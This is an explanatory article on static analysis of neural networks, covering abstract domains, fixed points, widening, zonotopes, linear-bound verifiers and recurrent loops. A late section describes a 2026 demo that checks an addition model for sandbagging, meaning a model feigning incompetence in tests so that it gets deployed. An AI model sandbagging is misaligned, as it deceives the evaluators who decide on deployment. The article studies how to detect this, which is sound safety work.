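# Static analysis of neural network internals: fixed points, sound guarantees and their limits

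## What static analysis computes, and which parts of a network it could be applied to

Static program analysis means working out what a computer program can do without running it. Optimising compilers and tools that look for errors in source code rely on it. While a test covers one run, a static analysis covers every run at once because it passes descriptions of sets of values through the program instead of single values. For example, if x always lies between 5 and 15, a compiler can leave out the check that x is a legal index into an array of 20 elements (Regehr, *Dataflow Analyses and Compiler Optimizations that Use Them, for Free*).

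A neural network is a program that multiplies, adds and applies a few simple nonlinear functions in a fixed order, using constants (the weights) that come from training. People who study its internals mostly run it on examples and look at the intermediate values, which amounts to testing. Could a static analysis that always terminates produce a description of one component, such as a neuron or an attention head, that covers everything the component can do?

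A description that covers every possible value is trivial to produce, because "any number at all" is one. The hard part is producing one that also excludes some numbers.

According to Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis*, Turing and Rice showed that all interesting properties of the behaviour of ordinary programs are undecidable, so an automatic analysis generally has to approximate. According to *Abstract Interpretation*, a page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, it is easy to design a tool that may run forever or miss behaviours, and much harder to design one that always finishes and misses nothing. A tool that also never raises a false alarm, a warning about something that cannot happen, is impossible in general.

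### Descriptions of sets

Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out the general theory, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. It starts from an abstract domain, which is the set of descriptions an analysis may use. The University of Washington's lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation* give a small domain of signs, consisting of "positive", "negative", "zero", "non-negative", a top element ⊤ that stands for any number and a bottom element ⊥ that stands for none. The concretisation function γ maps each description to the set of values it covers, so γ(non-negative) is every integer from 0 up. The abstraction function α maps a set of values to the tightest description that covers it. For example, α({2, 10, 0}) is non-negative, and α({−3, 2}) is ⊤ because no tighter description in the domain covers both numbers.

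Intervals are a finer domain, in which α({2, 10}) is [2, 10]. γ([2, 10]) contains nine integers, seven of which were not in the original set. The fewer extra values an analysis adds, the more precise it is.

A domain also needs an order, written S ⊑ T when T covers everything that S covers. For intervals, Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis Part 5* defines [l₁, h₁] ⊑ [l₂, h₂] to hold exactly when l₂ ≤ l₁ and h₁ ≤ h₂. The order is partial because neither [0, 2] nor [1, 3] contains the other. The domain is a lattice if every pair of descriptions has a least upper bound (the join, ⊔) and a greatest lower bound (the meet, ⊓). The join of [0, 1] and [8, 9] is [0, 9], the smallest interval that covers both, which also includes the values between 1 and 8.

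Each operation f of the program then needs a transfer function f#, which turns a description of the inputs into a description of the outputs. For addition on intervals it is [l₁, h₁] + [l₂, h₂] = [l₁ + l₂, h₁ + h₂]. The transfer function is sound when its result covers every output that can occur:

$$\text{for every } s \in \gamma(S),\quad f(s) \in \gamma(f^{\#}(S)).$$

Monotonicity also matters for loops. A transfer function is monotone if a wider input description never gives a narrower output description: S ⊑ T implies f#(S) ⊑ f#(T).

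A single mistake can easily make an analysis unsound. The Washington slides analyze a short function that takes a non-negative integer n and a ten-element array. The function sets a to 0. If n is at least 10, it subtracts 5 from n; otherwise, it adds 1 to n and copies the result into a. It then replaces a with |a − n| and reads the array at position a. The slides correctly give n in [1, ∞] and a in [0, 10] where the branches meet, but they then give [0, 9] for |a − n|. With those ranges, a − n runs from −∞ to 9, so its absolute value can be any non-negative integer. If n starts at 20, for example, the function changes n to 15, leaves a at 0, and reads position 15 of a ten-element array. A compiler that relied on [0, 9] would remove a bounds check that the program needs.

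Imprecision has milder consequences. If x is in [0, 1], the plain interval rule gives [−1, 1] for x − x, although the answer is always 0. This breaks nothing, but a compiler may miss an optimisation. Regehr describes a way to generate transfer functions automatically that treats soundness as a hard constraint and precision as a soft one. He also notes that transfer functions lose precision at the boundaries between instructions, and that a designer can recover some of it by handling a group of instructions together or by adding a special case for when both arguments come from the same source.

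### Iterating to a fixed point

Straight-line code needs one pass. A loop needs more, because the values at its top depend on the values that come back from its bottom. Take this one:

```
i := 0
while i < 1000:
    i := i + 3
```

Let X be the interval for i just before the test. Control reaches that point either from the first line, with i = 0, or from the end of the body, with some earlier value below 1000 plus 3. So X has to satisfy X = F(X), where

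$$F(X) = [0,0] \sqcup \big((X \sqcap [-\infty, 999]) + [3,3]\big).$$

The analysis starts from ⊥, the description that covers nothing, and applies F repeatedly. The first application gives [0, 0], the second [0, 3], the third [0, 6], and so on. Each interval contains the one before it because F is monotone. The 335th application gives [0, 1002], and the 336th changes nothing. This interval is the smallest fixed point of F, and it covers every value that i takes at the top of the loop.

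When the loop ends, i is at least 1000, so the analysis gives the interval [1000, 1002], although the actual value is always 1002. Also tracking congruences, which are facts of the form v = ax + b, would give the exact value, because i is always a multiple of 3 and 1002 is the only such number in the interval. Regehr proposes adding congruences to the LLVM compiler.

One reason such an iteration can end is that the lattice has finite height, meaning there is a limit on how long a strictly growing chain in it can be. *Data flow analysis*, part of the documentation for the C and C++ compiler Clang, uses a domain of sets with at most three integers, plus ⊥ and ⊤. A description in this domain can grow at most four times. For a loop that starts x at 0 and adds 1 an unknown number of times, the sets go {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2}, and then ⊤. With finite height and monotone transfer functions, the algorithm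 must terminate, though in the worst case every value ends up as ⊤, which is sound but useless.

Finite height guarantees that an analysis terminates, but it can still take too long to be practical. Intervals over 64-bit integers have finite height, but a chain can climb through about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, and EPFL's *Interval Analysis and Widening* notes that the height is multiplied by the number of variables and program points. Over unbounded integers, the height is infinite.

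The usual remedy is widening. A widening operator combines the old and new descriptions into one that covers both, and its designer must ensure that repeated widening eventually stops changing the description. The simplest operator for intervals keeps each bound that hasn't changed and replaces the others with infinity. In the loop above, the first application of F gives [0, 0] and the second gives [0, 3]. The upper bound has changed, so the widened interval is [0, ∞]. Applying F to that gives [0, 1002], which lies inside [0, ∞], so the iteration can stop after three applications.

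The interval X = [0, ∞] is a post-fixed point of F, meaning that F(X) ⊑ X, but not a fixed point. This is enough for soundness, by induction. The starting value of i lies in X, and whenever i lies in X at the top of the loop, it lies in X again one iteration later, so it never leaves X. Because F is monotone, F(X) is also a post-fixed point, so the analyst may keep the tighter interval [0, 1002] that the last application of F produced. Widening loses no precision in the end here because of the test i < 1000. In Clang's example the loop condition is unknown, so the upper bound would stay at infinity.

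EPFL also describes a gentler version that jumps only to a finite set of points, such as the integer constants in the program. In this loop those are 0, 3 and 1000, which would not have helped. The true bound, 1002, is larger than all of them, so the iteration would still have gone to infinity, one jump later.

### Merging at junctions, or following every path

Control flows meet at loops and after branches. When two branches meet, an analyst can either join their descriptions immediately and carry on with the result, or keep each path through the program separate and join only at the end.

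*A Unified Approach to Global Program Optimization* (Kildall, 1973) aims for the result of analysing every execution path separately. Its main example is constant propagation, which finds the variables that have the same known value at a given point whichever path execution took. In principle, one could follow each path from the entry to that point, work out the constants along it, and keep those common to all paths. But a program with a loop has infinitely many paths, so this procedure may not halt. Kildall's algorithm instead keeps one pool of facts per program point, merges incoming facts into it, and continues to the successors only if the pool has changed. Each change moves a pool one step along a chain, so with n points and chains of length at most h, there are at most n · h changes. The order of the visits does not affect the result.

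He then proved that the merged result equals the path-by-path result at every point, provided that each transfer function distributes over the merging: f#(S ⊔ T) = f#(S) ⊔ f#(T). (Kildall and the authors who followed him order facts the other way up, so they write meets where Clang writes joins. The mathematics is the same.)

Constant propagation does not have this property when it evaluates expressions. *Monotone Data Flow Analysis Frameworks* (Kam and Ullman, 1977) gives the standard counterexample. One branch sets A to 2 and B to 3, the other sets A to 3 and B to 2, and after the branches meet the program computes C := A + B. Analyzing each path separately gives C = 5. If the analysis merges the branches before evaluating the sum, it records A and B as unknown because neither has a single value, so C is unknown too.

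Intervals do a little better but are still imprecise. After the merge, A and B both lie in [2, 3], so their sum lies in [4, 6]. The pair of intervals for A and B is a box, which gives each variable its own range but doesn't record how the variables move together. It therefore loses the fact that A is high exactly when B is low.

Merging is always safe in a monotone framework, because monotonicity guarantees that the merged result covers the path-by-path result. But Kam and Ullman showed that for every monotone framework that isn't distributive, there is some program on which merging gives strictly less information. They also proved that no algorithm can compute the path-by-path result for all monotone frameworks, by reducing Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable string-matching problem, to that task. Clang's documentation mentions intermediate variants that explore paths separately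 for longer before joining them, which takes more computation.

### Summaries of procedures

A related problem arises when a program calls the same procedure from many places. A crude analysis could treat each call as a jump into the procedure and each return as a jump back to any of the callers. Values from one caller would then flow to all the others, and the analysis would cover many runs that cannot happen.

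*Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis* (Sharir and Pnueli, 1978) gives two ways around this. One labels every fact with the history of calls that led to it, so that the fact can return only to where it came from. The other, the functional approach, computes an input-output relation for each procedure, called a summary, and then treats each call as a single "super operation". The lecture slides *interprocedural analysis* give an example in the sign domain, a function that multiplies its argument by 6 and then by 7. Its summary is a table that maps positive, zero, negative and unknown each to itself, so the analysis can look up the result of any call without analysing the function again.

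A table like that needs a finite domain. Sharir and Pnueli show that their approaches always converge when procedures do not call themselves, but may not converge with recursion for problems such as constant propagation. Intervals over the real numbers give infinitely many possible inputs, so no table can be complete, and a usable summary has to be labeled with the set of inputs it covers. A summary for inputs in [0, 10] also holds for inputs in [2, 3], because [0, 10] contains [2, 3], but it is usually looser than one made for [2, 3].

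### The parts of a network

Networks fit this scheme more neatly than one might expect. Urban (2024), in *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, writes a small one out as source code. The basic unit is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a nonlinear function. With the most common such function, the ReLU or rectified linear unit, neuron j in layer i computes

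$$x_{i,j} = \max\Big(\sum_k w_{j,k}\, x_{i-1,k} + b_{i,j},\; 0\Big).$$

A layer is a set of neurons that all take the outputs of the previous layer as input. In Urban's program, one line computes the first neuron as −0.31 · x00 + 0.99 · x01 − 0.63, and a second line applies the ReLU, a conditional with two branches that sets the result to 0 if it is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Two layers of two such neurons contain four conditionals, so there are at most 16 paths through them. A network with a thousand ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, too many to follow one by one. Merging paths is safe and takes little computation, but it can discard information needed to compute a weighted sum exactly. At a neuron that adds A and B with weights of 1, the analysis would lose the 5, just as it did in Kam and Ullman's example.

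A feedforward network written out as a program has no loops, so an analysis can finish in one pass whatever abstract domain it uses, and the undecidability that limits the analysis of general programs does not arise. The main difficulties are precision and running time. Loops return when a network feeds its output back to itself. In the keynote abstract *Static Analysis from Code Graphs to Neural Networks*, Sui (2025) describes program analysis and network verification as sharing a foundation in abstraction, approximation and sound reasoning over large input spaces, and calls his own group's results "initial efforts".

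Large language models use the transformer, an architecture with more kinds of parts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it, so every later layer receives the sum of what the earlier layers added.

Attention heads move information between positions. From the vector at its own position a head computes a query q, and from each position j that it may look at, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. It turns the products of query and keys into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

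$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where d is the length of the key vectors. The weights in a neuron are constants. The weights in this average depend on the input, so the head multiplies varying quantities by one another, and a transfer function for it has to cope with that.

Normalisation is a rescaling step that usually comes before each attention or neuron layer. In its common form it subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range, and the division makes every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate.

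All of these parts have explicit formulas and known weights, so one can write a sound transfer function for each. Two other units come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "aims to explain how transformers convert inputs into outputs". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the components a method examines determine its granularity. Researchers in the field often want units that are larger than a neuron or that divide the network differently.

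A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some heads and neurons and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. For example, a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) observes that the methods that find circuits need activations from actual runs, access to internal states, or both. An analyst who wanted to cover all runs would first have to decide what values the rest of the network may feed into the circuit, because no formula determines the inputs of a subgraph taken on its own. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) lays down as an axiom that no single component of an explanation may introduce too much error, but adds that an explanation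 can satisfy this and still be inaccurate as a whole, since the errors can compound. Errors also compound in a sound analysis, but there they widen the final description, which still covers the true value.

The other unit is the learned feature. Single neurons often encode several unrelated concepts, a problem that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set, hoping that each feature has one meaning. Since it consists of ordinary layers, the same transfer functions apply to it. But it rebuilds the activations only approximately, and the original model never uses it, so a sound statement about the features is sound for the model only if the analysis also bounds the reconstruction error.

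## Propagating sets of values through a feedforward network

Goubault and Putot note in *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks* that analysing a feedforward network requires no fixed-point computation. Each neuron's formula refers only to earlier layers, so a single pass through the layers in order reaches the fixed point.

Because feedforward networks have no loops, designers can also use abstract domains that would be awkward in an ordinary program analysis. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that the popular domains for networks typically do not form a lattice. The lack of least upper bounds does little harm here, because a single pass through the network does not need the join that a loop analysis performs at the top of the loop.

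The remaining difficulty is precision, and how much an analyst needs depends on the question. Most of the work concerns local robustness. The analyst describes all images within a small distance of a given image, propagates that set, and checks that the correct class always scores highest. Some networks allow broader questions. Goubault and Putot give the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers proposed 45 small networks to replace a 2 GB lookup table. One property to prove is that the network advises "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Properties like this are hard to write down for images because, as Singh and colleagues note, a single pixel has no clear meaning.

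### Boxes

An affine layer computes y = Wx + b, a weighted sum plus a bias for each output. If input k lies in [lₖ, uₖ], the smallest possible value of output j uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative one:

$$\underline{y}_j = b_j + \sum_k \big(\max(w_{jk},0)\,l_k + \min(w_{jk},0)\,u_k\big).$$

Swapping l and u gives the largest value. For ReLU, the box rule turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so if l ≤ x ≤ u, then max(0, l) ≤ max(0, x) ≤ max(0, u). Each weight appears in two sums instead of one, so a box analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

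Goubault and Putot give a small network on which boxes work for a small input region but fail for a larger one. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from the two inputs, a ReLU follows, and the last layer again takes the sum and the difference, which are the scores o₁ and o₂. At the input (1, 0), class 1 wins. If each input may vary by 0.1, both middle values lie in [0.8, 1.2], so o₁ is in [1.6, 2.4] and o₂ is in [−0.4, 0.4], and class 1 wins everywhere in the region. If each input may vary by 0.3, the middle values lie in [0.4, 1.6], and the score intervals are [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2]. These overlap, so the analysis cannot show that class 1 wins throughout the region.

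Class 1 does win throughout the larger region. The middle values are never negative there, so the ReLUs have no effect and the network computes o₁ = 2x₁, in [1.4, 2.6], and o₂ = 2x₂, in [−0.6, 0.6]. The box's ranges are twice as wide as these. All of the extra width comes from the affine layers, because the box does not record that the two middle values depend on the same two inputs.

Regehr's advice to handle a group of instructions together helps at the last step. The difference o₁ − o₂ is twice the second middle value, so if the analyst computes the difference directly, the box gives [0.8, 3.2] and the proof succeeds. Doing the same for the hidden layers is harder because a ReLU comes between them.

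### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps these relations. It describes each neuron by a linear expression in shared unknowns,

$$\hat{x} = c_0 + c_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + c_r\varepsilon_r, \qquad \varepsilon_i \in [-1,1],$$

where the εᵢ are noise symbols, each standing for some unknown number between −1 and 1. An input in [l, u] becomes (l + u)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·ε with a symbol of its own. To get an interval back, the analyst takes c₀ plus or minus the sum of the |cᵢ|.

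Affine layers introduce no error, because a weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear. The expression for x − x is 0, whereas the interval rule gave [−1, 1]. In the network above, the inputs are 1 + 0.3ε₁ and 0.3ε₂, and the middle values are 1 + 0.3ε₁ + 0.3ε₂ and 1 + 0.3ε₁ − 0.3ε₂. The scores are 2 + 0.6ε₁ and 0.6ε₂, which give the true ranges.

ReLU has three cases, depending on the interval [l, u] of its input. If l ≥ 0, the output expression is the input expression. If u ≤ 0, it is 0. If l < 0 < u, the sign is undecided, and the graph of ReLU has a bend in it that no zonotope can follow exactly. The usual solution encloses the graph between two parallel lines. Take a lower line s·x with a slope s between 0 and 1. It lies below the ReLU everywhere and touches it at 0. The upper line has to clear the graph at both ends, which are −s·l above the lower line on the left and (1 − s)·u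 above it on the right. The larger of these two gaps is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$\lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \qquad \text{with a gap of}\quad \mu = \frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

The transfer function is then

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\hat{x} + \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}.$$

Soundness requires that λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λx + μ for every x in [l, u]. The lower inequality holds because λ is between 0 and 1, so λx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. The upper line meets the graph of ReLU at (l, 0) and (u, u), and since ReLU is convex, its graph lies on or below the line between those points. So in every actual run, ReLU(x) equals λx plus some number between 0 and μ, and some value of the new symbol in [−1, 1] gives exactly that number. The old symbols keep their values, so the relations to other neurons still hold. Applying this argument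 layer by layer proves soundness for the whole network.

Each undecided neuron adds a symbol that every later weighted sum must include. With r symbols, an affine layer takes about r times as much computation as in an ordinary run.

The lower line also falls below zero, to λl at the left end, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A network in Tsao's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) shows both effects. Its inputs are x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [2, 3], its hidden neurons are a₁ = ReLU(0.8x₁ − 0.7x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂), and its output is o = −a₁ + 0.4a₂. The task is to prove o ≥ 0.5. The first neuron is undecided, with an input in [−1.3, 0.2]. The box gives [0.44, 1.08] for o, and its lower bound is too low to prove the property. The zonotope gives about [0.547, 1.147], which proves it. However, the true range is [0.64, 1.08], so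 the zonotope's upper bound is too high where the box's was exact.

### An example where each domain wins once

For example, suppose two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), where x lies in [−1, 1]. Then h₁ + h₂ is |x|, which ranges over [0, 1], and h₁ − h₂ is x, which ranges over [−1, 1].

The box bounds both h₁ and h₂ by [0, 1]. This gives a range of [0, 2] for their sum, which is twice as wide as the true range, and [−1, 1] for their difference, which is exact.

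For the zonotope, x is ε₁. Both neurons are undecided with l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/2, and

$$\hat{h}_1 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_2, \qquad \hat{h}_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac12\varepsilon_1 + \tfrac14\varepsilon_3.$$

The ε₁ terms cancel in the sum, leaving 1/2 + ε₂/4 + ε₃/4, which gives exactly [0, 1]. The difference is ε₁ + ε₂/4 − ε₃/4, which gives [−1.5, 1.5].

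The box fails on the sum because it allows h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time. This doesn't affect the difference, whose extremes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both of these points really occur. The zonotope fails on the difference because it treats the error symbols ε₂ and ε₃ as unrelated. They are equal in every actual run, because each ReLU exceeds its lower line by |x|/2, so the two errors would cancel if the analysis used the same symbol for both.

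Neither domain is always better, so an analyst with enough compute can run both. Each result is sound, so the true value lies in the intersection of the two intervals. In this example, the intersection is exact for both the sum and the difference.

### Linear bounds traced back to the input

A third domain bounds each neuron with a lower and an upper linear function of neurons in earlier layers, and also keeps an ordinary interval for it. DeepPoly and CROWN are the standard versions. For an affine layer, both functions are the weighted sum itself. For an undecided ReLU, the upper function is the same line λx + μ as before, but the lower function no longer has to be parallel to it. The usual choice for the lower function is 0 if u ≤ −l and x otherwise, because this leaves the smaller area between the lines.

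To bound a neuron, the analysis starts from its linear functions and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it replaces each variable with a positive coefficient by its upper function, and each variable with a negative coefficient by its lower function. Each replacement can only raise the expression, so the final bound is sound. Terms in the same input cancel along the way.

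In the two-neuron example, the rule gives 0 as the lower function, so 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ x/2 + 1/2 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ −x/2 + 1/2. Adding the upper functions gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. Since h₂ ≥ 0, h₁ − h₂ ≤ x/2 + 1/2, which is at most 1, and by the same argument h₁ − h₂ is at least −1. These bounds are exact. On Tsao's network, the linear bounds also match the better endpoint from each of the other domains.

| | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | o | Order of cost for L layers of n neurons |
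|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0.64, 1.08] | |
| Box | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] | [0.44, 1.08] | n²L |
| Zonotope with r symbols | [0, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [0.547, 1.147] | n²Lr |
| Linear bounds | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [0.547, 1.08] | n³L² |

The substitution also takes time. According to Singh and colleagues, the time to bound one neuron is quadratic in the width of the layers and linear in their number, and a full analysis does this for every neuron. An analyst can save time by stopping the substitution early, but substituting through more layers does not always tighten the bounds. In an example from Urban's lecture, with two inputs in [0, 1], one output gets the range [0, 5] if the substitution stops after one layer, [2, 5.5] after two, [1, 5] after three and [2, 5] at the inputs. Implementations therefore compute an interval at each step and keep the highest lower bound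 and the lowest upper bound.

Linear bounds can still be looser than a zonotope. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x) − x/2 for x in [−1, 1], where the true range is [0, 0.5]. The zonotope gives this range exactly because its slope for this ReLU is 1/2, which cancels the −x/2 term. Linear bounds that use 0 as the lower function give [−0.5, 0.5].

The lower line is sound for any slope from 0 to 1, so the analyst can choose a different slope for each neuron. If both lower lines in the two-neuron example have slope s, the bounds on the difference are [−1 − s, 1 + s]. Slope 0 gives the exact range, slope 1/2 gives the same answer as the zonotope, and slope 1 gives [−2, 2]. For ReLU(x) − x/2, however, the best slope is 1/2. Because the best slope depends on the property being verified, the verifier α-CROWN (2021) tunes all the slopes for that property by gradient descent. The bounds are sound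 at every step, so the tuning can stop at any time.

### From AI2 to the current verifiers

The use of the box domain for networks dates back at least to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. Urban credits a 2018 system with the first use of abstract interpretation to verify that a network's predictions are stable. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues treated ReLU as a program analyser treats a conditional. For each neuron, AI2 intersects the current description with x < 0 and sets the neuron to 0, intersects the same description with x ≥ 0 and leaves the neuron unchanged, and then joins the two results. This works for any domain with the necessary operations. But the intersection of a zonotope with a half-space is generally not a zonotope, and neither is the union of two zonotopes, so both steps add values that cannot occur.

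AI2 proved robustness properties of convolutional image classifiers with 53,000 neurons and fully connected ones with 1,800. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took a few minutes where Reluplex, an exact solver, took hours. Zonotopes proved substantially more properties than boxes, a difference the two-neuron example might not suggest. This is partly because realistic networks have many affine layers with hundreds of inputs per neuron, where the relations between neurons that a box drops matter a great deal.

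Later in 2018, DeepZ replaced the split and join with the direct formula that uses slope u/(u − l). CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) introduced the separate linear bounds, and Singh and colleagues treat these two as a single domain. Singh and colleagues also explain why the relational domains of ordinary program analysis did not transfer to neural networks. For example, octagons, which bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, are no more precise than boxes on a network's weighted sums and require more computation.

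All of these methods except AI2 handle each ReLU in a layer separately, which also loses information. Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2. When x₁ + x₂ = 2, neither input can be negative, so the outputs add up to 2, but the separate upper lines, x₁/2 + 1 and x₂/2 + 1, allow a total of 3. Urban describes a method from 2019 that bounds small groups of ReLUs together. It limits the total to 2 in this case, and its developers tested it on networks of up to 100,000 neurons.

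*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT (2024)* says that the accuracy of such an analysis depends heavily on the domain. Current tools mostly avoid committing to one domain, and many run boxes first, then use a domain that needs more computation only for the properties that boxes cannot prove. For practical verification, Singh and colleagues recommend α,β-CROWN, ERAN, Marabou and PyRAT, whose results appear in the reports of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. α,β-CROWN combines the tuned slopes with splitting into cases. The largest applications that Singh and colleagues list involve networks of up to a million neurons, or more than 100 layers.

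### Two demonstrations from 2026

Researchers mostly use these methods to answer questions about image classifiers. In March 2026 the programmer Samuel Gélineau, who writes as gelisam, published two small interactive demonstrations in a blog post, *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026). They apply the same kind of analysis, which he calls range analysis, to questions about safety, and both are meant never to label an unsafe network as safe.

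The first, gelisam's *Range Analysis experiment*, trains a network to control a robot that sorts dominoes. The network reads eight bits and should return 1 if the domino has an odd number of dots, which makes the robot incinerate it, or −1 if the number is even. An emergency stop button sets the first four bits to 1111, and the network must then return −1 for all 16 combinations of the other four. Training usually leaves a few mistakes, on different inputs each time, and the check has to show that none of them is among these 16.

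The analysis computes the smallest and largest value each neuron can take while the last four bits vary. If the largest final output is below 0, the network classifies all 16 inputs correctly, and gelisam calls it "safe in theory". "Safe in practice" means that the network passes when all 16 inputs are run. Running 16 inputs is easy, and the demonstration shows both results side by side for visitors to compare. With 40 free bits there would be about a trillion inputs to run, while the computation needed for the range analysis would still be proportional to the number of weights.

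The analysis can reject a network that is safe in practice. One reason is that intervals for the four free bits also contain fractions, which the network never receives. gelisam gives a geometric example of the same problem. To check every image within distance r of a photograph of a fish, the analysis encloses this ball of images in a cube with sides of length 2r. It can then reject the network because of a single misclassified point in a corner of the cube, outside the ball. The corners take up about a fifth of the cube in two dimensions and more than 99% in ten.

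The second demonstration concerns sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be incompetent during testing so that people will deploy it. The model adds numbers, and gelisam arranges its inputs in a grid, with one row for each context (a test or a deployment) and one column for each set of numbers. He assumes that a sandbagging model would stop pretending once deployed, so at least one row would have no mistakes. A model with a mistake in every row therefore counts as honest.

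The check looks for a column in which every answer is wrong, because such a column means that every row contains a mistake. Every entry in a column has the same correct sum, so it is enough to show that the range of outputs for that column excludes that sum.

Again, the check can reject a model that is not sandbagging. Suppose a model gets the first sum wrong in one context, the second in another and the third in the last. It makes a mistake in every context, so it is honest by the definition, but the check rejects it because no single sum is wrong in all three contexts.

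If the check accepts a model, it proves the formal property, which is weaker here than the word "honest" suggests. A model could fail half of the sums in every test but only one sum in a million in deployment. If it got that one sum wrong everywhere, the check would accept it, although most people would say it was sandbagging.

gelisam argues that wrong rejections are usually acceptable. Deploying a dangerous model could do irreparable damage, while rejecting a safe one means only that the developers keep training until they find a model that the verifier accepts, and get the benefits a bit later. At the end of the same post he admits that this "doesn't actually work", and that he had to change the training algorithm. His code makes the analysis differentiable, so that training can adjust the weights to narrow the computed ranges as well as to reduce mistakes. A setting controls how much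 weight the ranges get, and at 0% networks that are safe in practice but fail the check turn up especially often.

This agrees with what Singh and colleagues say about larger networks. Ordinary training does not optimise for ease of verification, so more of it won't necessarily help. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss. This makes networks easier to verify, but an imprecise verifier can constrain the weights so much that accuracy drops significantly. A wrong rejection can therefore lead to a less capable model as well as a delay.

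gelisam also reports that attention layers make the computed ranges uselessly wide, and he plans to use a different analysis for them.

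## Loops and repeated passes: when the iteration ends

Some networks have loops, unlike the feedforward networks of the previous section. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. An equilibrium model applies the same layer repeatedly until the values stop changing and computes its output from the final vector, so a fixed point is part of the network's definition. A language model produces one token, appends it to its input and runs again. Verifiers can add another loop by passing bounds forwards and backwards through the same layers several times, since each pass may narrow the bounds a little further.

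According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the loops of recurrent networks are very simple because the number of iterations equals the length of the input. An analyst who knows the length can copy the layer once per item and analyse the result as a feedforward network. This technique, called unrolling, always ends. But the unrolled network grows with the sequence, and a proof for sequences of 20 items does not cover sequences of 21.

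### A convergent loop whose analysis diverges

Suppose a single recurrent neuron has the update s ← 0.5s + x, where s starts at 0 and every x lies in [0, 1]. The interval for s starts at [0, 0] and grows to [0, 1], [0, 1.5] and then [0, 1.75]. After n steps its upper bound is 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, which approaches 2 but never reaches it, so in exact arithmetic the iteration never ends. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the bound rounds up to 2 at step 54 and then stops growing.

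Plain widening ends almost immediately but gives the useless result [0, ∞]. Applying the update again does not narrow this interval, because the loop has no test like the i < 1000 that bounded the integer loop in the first section.

Guessing an interval and checking it works better than growing one from [0, 0]. The update maps [0, 4] to [0, 3], which lies inside [0, 4], so [0, 4] is a post-fixed point and covers every state the neuron can reach. Any interval [0, c] with c ≥ 2 would also work, because 0.5c + 1 ≤ c exactly when c ≥ 2. Applying the update again gives [0, 2.5], then [0, 2.25], and so on. The upper bound never reaches 2 here either, but the analyst can stop at any point. Every interval in this sequence is sound, whereas the intervals that grew from [0, 0] all leave out some reachable states.

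With two neurons, even guessing can fail. Consider an update that rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9:

$$s \leftarrow 0.9\begin{pmatrix}\cos 45° & -\sin 45°\\ \sin 45° & \cos 45°\end{pmatrix}s \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.636 & -0.636\\ 0.636 & 0.636\end{pmatrix}s.$$

Each step brings every state 10% closer to the origin, so the network converges from any start. Suppose the analysis starts with a square box. Each step rotates the square by 45°, and the smallest upright box around the tilted square is √2 times as wide. The width of the box therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.414, or about 1.27, at every step. After eight steps, the true set is an upright square again, with sides 0.43 times their original length, while the sides of the box are 6.9 times their original length.

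A bigger starting box would not help. If a box has widths w₁ and w₂, both new widths are 0.636(w₁ + w₂). Their total is 1.27 times the old total, so the new box cannot fit inside the old one. The only bounded box that the update maps into itself is the single point at the origin. So a component's convergence does not guarantee that an analysis of it will converge.

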